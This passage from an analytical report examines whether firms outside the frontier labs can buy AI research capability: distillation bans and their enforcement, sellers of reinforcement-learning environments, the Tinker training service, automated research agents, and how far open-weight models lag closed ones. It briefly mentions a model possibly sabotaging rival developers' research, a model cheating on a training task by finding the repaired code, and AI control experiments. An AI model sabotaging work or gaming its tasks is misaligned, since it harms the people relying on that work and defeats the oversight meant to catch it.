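Published evidence can't settle whether the advantage that Mertens and colleagues found for DeepSeek over a typical small developer came from better methods, from training on other companies' outputs, or from both. The best test would be to train the same model with and without those outputs, which only the developers concerned could do.

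A model's answers can teach another model how to solve a problem, but they don't contain the seller's training code or the results of its failed experiments, so these are hard to copy through distillation. The main-cause account would therefore be more convincing for abilities such as mathematics, where worked solutions make good training data, than for how efficiently a company trains its models.

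### How well the terms work

Staff at rival developers have used each other's tools despite the ban on building competing models. According to Anthropic, OpenAI's staff used Claude Code in 2025. Some Google DeepMind employees may use it too, possibly with permission, since Google is a large investor in Anthropic and sells Claude through its cloud service. Anthropic evidently expects other developers to use Fable. When it put the model on general sale, it added to its risk assessment the possibility of the model undermining research at other well-resourced AI developers.

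Large-scale copying is hard to spot by looking at one account at a time. Anthropic's figures for the three Chinese developers average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. The seller has to link the accounts, for example through shared payment details or near-identical prompts. Anthropic requires business customers to help verify their identity and how they use Claude, but people willing to open fraudulent accounts may also lie about both.

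Breaches are rare, so even an accurate automatic filter can flag mostly innocent requests. Suppose one request in 10,000 helps to build a rival model, and a filter catches 90% of these but also flags 0.1% of innocent requests. Out of a million requests, it would flag 90 breaches and about 1,000 innocent requests, so only about 8% of the flagged requests would be breaches. The seller could investigate flagged requests, but blocking them all would mostly affect innocent customers.

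Privacy promises also limit how closely a seller can monitor its customers. OpenAI reserved the right to use customers' content to enforce its policies. Google stores paying Gemini API customers' prompts for a limited time, but says it uses them only to detect violations of its Prohibited Use Policy and to meet legal duties. Its ban on competing models is in a different document, so Google may have little room to search the stored prompts for violations of that ban.

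Another method is to examine the finished model, which might repeat another model's unusual phrases or call itself Claude. But the web now contains a lot of text written by chatbots, and a developer might have collected it without having an account. A developer who never agreed to Anthropic's terms isn't bound by them. A developer can also avoid the problem by distilling an open-weight model whose licence permits it.

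The penalties for a breach differ between companies. Anthropic can suspend a customer if it reasonably believes the customer has broken the rule. But its contract excludes claims for lost profits and, in most cases, limits damages to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A rival that spent $1 million on Claude in that period would owe at most $1 million under that limit, even if the breach saved it far more. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement allowed claims for lost profits when a customer broke its usage restrictions, and removed the limit on damages for wilful misconduct.

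The terms probably work best against established companies that would lose a valuable supplier and damage their reputation if caught breaking them. They are much weaker against a developer abroad that uses false names and doesn't expect a court to enforce the terms against it.

### Protection against free-riding or exclusion of rivals

Anthropic defends its ban on training competing models on Claude's outputs partly as protection for its investment, arguing that customers who do this use its infrastructure to build direct rivals. It adds that the new models may lack Claude's safety controls and that Anthropic cannot monitor how people use them.

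Free-riding could save competitors a lot of money. If the 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens of output each, they would total 32 billion tokens and cost about $1.3 million at $40 per million tokens, the current price of output from GPT-6.2 Astra or Mythos 5.2. That is about 1% of the estimated cost of a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and that estimate excludes the experiments behind the run. Developers would have less reason to pay for those experiments, or to sell the resulting models, if competitors could copy most of the benefit so cheaply.

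This argument is much weaker for ordinary programming. A rival that pays to have Claude fix a bug in its training software gets the repair but doesn't copy Claude's ability to repair software. Barring that use protects Anthropic's lead, but it doesn't stop anyone from taking Anthropic's work without paying.

The ban can also leave a newcomer without a good supplier, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have some version of it. All three sell models broad enough to compete with almost any new general-purpose model, so a start-up can't escape the rule by switching between them. Anthropic can also end a business customer's contract for any reason with 30 days' notice.

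A narrower rule would prevent most free-riding and restrict competition less. Sellers could forbid customers from training competing models on their outputs but allow them to use coding agents for any lawful engineering work. Sellers would give up part of their protection against rivals' research, which is probably why none of the three has adopted such a rule.

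## Specialist firms that sell parts of AI research

A start-up that is barred from using Claude, GPT or Gemini to build a rival model can buy much of what it needs from other firms. Some sell the practice tasks that models train on, others sell training as a service, and a few build systems that run experiments and write up the results. These firms are the best evidence for the market that readers took Drexler to describe, because there are many of them and most do one kind of work. But many depend on frontier developers, either as their main customers or as suppliers of the models they use.

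### Practice tasks and expert data

A reinforcement-learning environment is a simulated setting in which a model practises tasks and an automatic grader scores the results. Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI in early 2026, give the example of a code repository with a bug. The model can read, change and run the files. The grader checks whether the program passes its tests, and training makes the model more likely to use the strategies that succeeded.

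Good tasks are hard to make. A model learns by comparing its better attempts with its worse ones, so it learns nothing from a task that it always fails or always passes. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%. If a model succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

A model that succeeds at a task 2% of the time will fail all of 64 attempts about 27% of the time, and all of 128 attempts about 8% of the time. Tasks can also become too easy, and a developer might drop one once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Sellers therefore have to keep producing harder tasks as models improve. They also have to prevent cheating, such as a model finding the repaired code in a later version of the repository.

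The sellers include specialist start-ups such as Mechanize, which Barnett and Erdil co-founded. Older data companies, including Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, used to sell mainly human-labelled data and now sell environments too. Their advantage is finding people quickly. Kim (2026) explains in *Mercor* that AI developers need thousands of specialists to judge answers and build environments, while traditional recruiters take months to find them.

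Barber and Denain collected these prices:

| What the buyer gets | Usual price |
|---|---|
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| A working copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| A contract for one quarter | Often six or seven figures |
| Exclusive use | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |

The price of exclusivity matters most in determining who holds research capability. A seller that can charge one customer 4.5 times the normal price needs at least five ordinary customers to earn more by selling widely. Only a few developers spend heavily on such tasks, so an exclusive deal will often earn the seller more. A rich developer can therefore keep a research input from its rivals even when an independent firm makes it.

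The largest spending figure comes from The Information, which reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $1,000 per task, $1 billion would buy a million tasks. Training on them would cost more than buying them, since Mechanize estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computing per task. Anthropic may have spent much less than it discussed, and no published figure covers the whole market.

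These sellers depend heavily on a few customers. Palazzolo reported in *Everyone Wants To Be a Reinforcement Learning Startup* that investors were hearing from dozens of reinforcement-learning start-ups a week. But The Information has also reported, from company documents, that Mercor's fast growth relies on the biggest AI companies. Those companies can also do the work themselves. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers had been building substantially more environments in-house. Building in-house saves them the seller's margin and hides what they are training their models to do.

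Developers also know AI research better than any supplier does, so the environments that would help most in automating it are the ones they are most likely to build themselves. Outsiders can still get simpler environments. Prime Intellect, which runs a public hub for environments, has offered bounties for AI research tasks such as training a small language model as fast as possible.

The number of sellers may fall as larger firms buy smaller ones. Futurum Group's *Mercor Bets on Real-World AI Training* reports that Mercor is acquiring the environment specialist Deeptune. For now, this is a real market with many specialised sellers, but it is weaker evidence about AI research automation because much of what buyers pay for is people's work writing and checking tasks.

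### Tinker and training as a service

Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, sells access to tools for post-training, the stage that turns a general model into a better assistant, programmer or specialist. Its service, Tinker, began as a private test in October 2025 and went on general sale on December 12, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The company wanted to give everyone the kind of training interface that frontier developers use internally, according to its *One Year of Tinker* (2026).

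Suppose a firm has records of 1,000 failed training runs and knows what caused each failure. It wants a model that can diagnose new ones.

1. The firm's program, which runs on an ordinary computer, sends Tinker the record of one failure. Tinker returns 64 diagnoses from the model.
2. The program compares each diagnosis with the true cause and gives it a score.
3. Tinker works out how to change the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely, using a formula that the firm has chosen.
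4. Tinker makes the change, and the program moves on to the next failure.

Tinker splits the computation across many chips, schedules the work and recovers from hardware faults. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker*, the customer supplies the data, the scoring, the training formula and the tests that show whether the model has improved. The service therefore replaces a team of infrastructure engineers but leaves the research decisions to the customer. Thinking Machines Lab also publishes worked examples, because many small details affect the result.

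Tinker keeps costs down with a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model consists largely of big tables of numbers. LoRA leaves each original table *W* unchanged and trains two thin tables, *B* and *A*, whose product it adds:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 32 columns and *A* has 32 rows, together they contain only 262,144 numbers, a sixty-fourth as many. Many customers can then share the same chips. Thinking Machines Lab thinks LoRA works as well as full training for many purposes, especially reinforcement learning, but nobody can use it to build a new general-purpose model from scratch.

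A small company can afford the prices. Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing* lists separate rates for generating answers and for training on them. There are 64 diagnoses for each of the 1,000 failures, so if each diagnosis is 5,000 tokens long, one pass through the records uses 320 million tokens.

| Model | Generating, per million tokens | Training, per million tokens | Cost of one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
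| Inkling 2 Small | $1.00 | $1.50 | $800 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $25.00 | $32.00 | $18,240 |

The totals exclude the small cost of reading the records. Buying 1,000 tasks of similar difficulty from a specialist would cost between $200,000 and $2 million, so a customer like this would spend much more on data than on training.

Tinker's first customers were researchers. A Princeton group used it to train models that prove theorems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used it for experiments on controlling AI systems. Businesses came later, some to train models for financial judgement or hardware design. Thinking Machines Lab says some of these models beat frontier models at their particular tasks, and that it never trains on customers' content. The company therefore doesn't seem to need frontier developers as customers, unlike the sellers of environments.

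Thinking Machines Lab does need other developers to supply the models that customers train on Tinker. Tinker started with 14 models from two families, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, and has since added others from Moonshot, DeepSeek, Nvidia and OpenAI. These are open-weight models, so their makers cannot withdraw the versions already on Tinker. Customers can download what they have trained and run it elsewhere, which makes them less dependent on Thinking Machines Lab.

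The company has also reduced its dependence by training its own models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) introduced the first in July 2026. The newest, Inkling 2 Small, can do some of the work that Tinker's customers otherwise do themselves. In one of the company's examples, it wrote its own tests, prepared data, compared training methods and corrected its mistakes while adapting Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. The job took 4 hours and 17 minutes and cost $426, according to 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026). The adapted model's prediction error on new data was about 15% lower. The company chose this example, so it is weak evidence of how often such jobs fail, but it shows an outsider buying both the training service and an agent to operate it.

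### Systems that run whole experiments

Several groups have built systems that carry out a whole research project, from idea to result. The best known early one was the AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI released in August 2024. It proposed an idea, changed a template program to test it, ran the experiments, wrote a paper and reviewed it. Sakana put the cost at about $15 a paper, most of it spent on rented language models.

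That figure was the cost of producing a paper, whether or not the paper was any good. When the computer scientist Joeran Beel and colleagues tested the system independently, five of its twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. The system also presented well-known ideas as new.

The second version of Sakana's system, released in April 2025, no longer needed a template and explored many variations of an experiment at once. With the organisers' agreement, Sakana submitted three papers the system had written to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as planned. The result is impressive for 2025 but easy to overrate, because Sakana had picked the three papers from a larger batch, workshops accept a much larger share of papers than the main conference does, and the company judged none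 of the three good enough for the main conference.

AIDE, from the start-up Weco, does a narrower job. A user supplies a task and a way of scoring the answer. AIDE writes a program, scores it, and then repairs it, improves it or tries a different approach, keeping a tree of all its attempts. Google's AlphaEvolve and its open-source copies work similarly. Weco has published AIDE's code and also sells a hosted service. People who run the free version pay only for a language model and computing time.

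In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published an even simpler system called autoresearch. A coding agent edits the program that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes on one chip, and keeps the edit if the model has improved. In a run of about two days, it tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together they cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The software is free, and renting a chip for two days at $2 an hour costs $96, plus fees for using the agent.

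Some newer companies use their research systems themselves. Clark's *Automating AI Research* reports that Recursive Superintelligence raised $500 million to automate AI research, and that another start-up, Mirendil, wants to build systems that excel at it. Recursive's system, the Eureka Machine, helped the company build a small coding model called Flint in less than four months. According to Recursive's *Introducing Flint*, the system worked on almost every stage, including data, training methods and the software that runs the model. Flint has 40 billion parameters and can run on a laptop. On several coding tests, it scores higher than other models of its type with fewer than 50 billion parameters.

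New firms that automate AI research will not necessarily sell that automation. Recursive, for example, calls Flint a practical test of the Eureka Machine. If Recursive keeps the machine in-house and releases only the models, it will be doing what critics expected of a frontier developer, though on a much smaller scale.

### How well the systems work

OpenAI's MLE-bench allows a fair comparison between AIDE and other systems. It consists of 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate machine-learning model for a given set of data. An agent has 24 hours for each contest, and its entry counts as a success if it would have won at least a bronze medal against the human competitors. In 2024 OpenAI's researchers ran the same language model, GPT-4o, inside three different harnesses:

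| Harness | Language model | Contests with a medal |
|---|---|---|
| MLAB | GPT-4o | 0.8% |
| OpenHands | GPT-4o | 4.4% |
| AIDE | GPT-4o | 8.7% |
| AIDE | o1-preview | 16.9% |

The first three rows use the same model, so the differences between them come from the harness. AIDE had twice the success rate of the next best harness, and replacing GPT-4o with a stronger model doubled the rate again. A small firm's software could therefore add as much as a new model from a frontier developer, at least in 2024. Clark reports that by February 2026 the best system, a Gemini 3 model with a search procedure, was winning medals in 64.4% of the contests.

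Kaggle contests come with data and an exact score, which researchers usually have to create themselves. PostTrainBench is closer to real AI research. An agent receives a benchmark and one of four small models that have had only basic training, and has to train the model further to raise its score. In April 2026 the best agents scored 25–28% on average, while the finished versions released by the models' own developers scored 51%.

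The agents had an advantage in this comparison because they could concentrate on one benchmark at a time, whereas the developers wanted models that would be useful for many things. But the developers presumably had far more time and computing power. PostTrainBench tests general-purpose agents such as Claude and GPT, so it does not show whether Sakana's or Weco's software would do better.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes that AI can automate vast parts of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, but he is unsure how much AI research it can automate. In his view, most progress comes from scaling up a system, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which takes few radical ideas. If he is right, a modest AI system that makes many attempts could produce much of this progress, though it would still need enough chips to run tests at a large scale.

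### Open-weight models as a foundation

All of these systems need a strong language model, and an outsider can avoid renting one from a rival by using an open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long such models take to catch up with closed ones. For each open-weight model, it finds the first date on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

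On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. That gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4, and it grows by a day for every day without a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

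Other measures put the gap somewhat higher. Epoch AI finds an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. The length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models in Mozilla's estimate, so the best closed models can handle tasks about

2<sup>4.4/5.5</sup> ≈ 1.74

times as long. Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4–6 months on public benchmarks but 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

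These comparisons leave out unreleased models, as Raschka points out for his own figures. METR tested Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, over ten working days before its release. Anthropic therefore had a model at Kimi's level at least 107 days before December 3, and probably longer. Its newest internal models may be well beyond Fable 5.2. An outsider using Kimi to compete with Anthropic's researchers faces the gap between Kimi and those internal models, and nobody outside Anthropic can measure that gap.

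The gap is already small on some research tasks. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports results on 69 problems in writing faster kernels, with four attempts at the whole set and ten hours for each. On average, GPT-6 Astra solved 63, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 60.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 60. On version 1.2 of PostTrainBench, the open-weight GLM-5.3-Flash scored 36.8%, higher than the best agents scored in April, though changes to the test may explain part of the difference.

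Kimi is also cheap to use. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). A firm that doesn't want to send its research to Moonshot can run the model itself. Kimi's 2.8 trillion parameters, at one byte each, would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Renting those chips at $2 an hour each costs about $613,000 a year, and a working system would need some more chips for its calculations.

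An outsider that relies on open-weight models still depends on companies such as Moonshot to keep releasing them. Those companies could stop, or governments could intervene. Mozilla notes that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and declined to impose one. Existing copies would survive a ban but would soon be out of date. Open-weight developers also rarely explain how they made their models. None of the sixteen notable releases Mozilla examined included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

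### What a well-funded outsider could assemble

The prices above allow a rough one-year budget, excluding salaries, for a company with 20 researchers that wants to automate as much of its AI research as it can.

| Purchase | Sellers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agents, used as heavily as OpenAI's median researcher uses them | Frontier developers, or hosts of open-weight models | $3 million |
| 2,000 tasks at $1,000 and five detailed environments at $300,000 | Mercor, Surge, Mechanize and others | $3.5 million |
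| 100 passes of training on Kimi K3.1 Pro | Thinking Machines Lab | $1.8 million |
| Software that plans, runs and compares experiments | AIDE, autoresearch and other open-source projects | Free |
| 1,000 H100 chips for experiments | Cloud companies | $17.5 million |

The total is about $26 million, which many companies and some universities could afford. Every item except perhaps the training service has more than one possible supplier, and the company could replace that service by hiring engineers and renting more chips. It could then have agents propose changes to a model, test them overnight and train on the successful attempts. People would still have to connect the parts, since the sellers did not design them to work together.

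The company's biggest shortage would be computing power. OpenAI had the equivalent of roughly 870,000 H100 chips for research at the end of 2025, so this company would have about 0.11% as much. By Tadepalli's formula, a laboratory with the same research labour as OpenAI but that little computing power would make software progress at about 5% of OpenAI's rate. This company would be slower still because it would have only 20 researchers, though it could also use everything other groups publish. Matching OpenAI's chips would cost about $15 billion a year at $2 per chip per hour.

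The company also could not buy the records of a frontier developer's failed experiments, and it would have trouble finding methods that work only at large scale. No one sells a dependable substitute for an experienced research director, either. AIDE and autoresearch need a person to choose the goal and the score. The AI Scientist chooses its own questions, but the evidence mainly shows that it can choose ones good enough for a workshop paper.

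Such a company would be better placed to build a small or specialised model than a frontier one. Flint is an encouraging example and fits the finding by Mertens and colleagues that know-how matters more in small, efficient models. The company could buy nearly everything it needed to make and sell a good coding model for laptops, but to overtake Anthropic it would have to raise billions of dollars for chips and do for itself the research that Anthropic does not sell.
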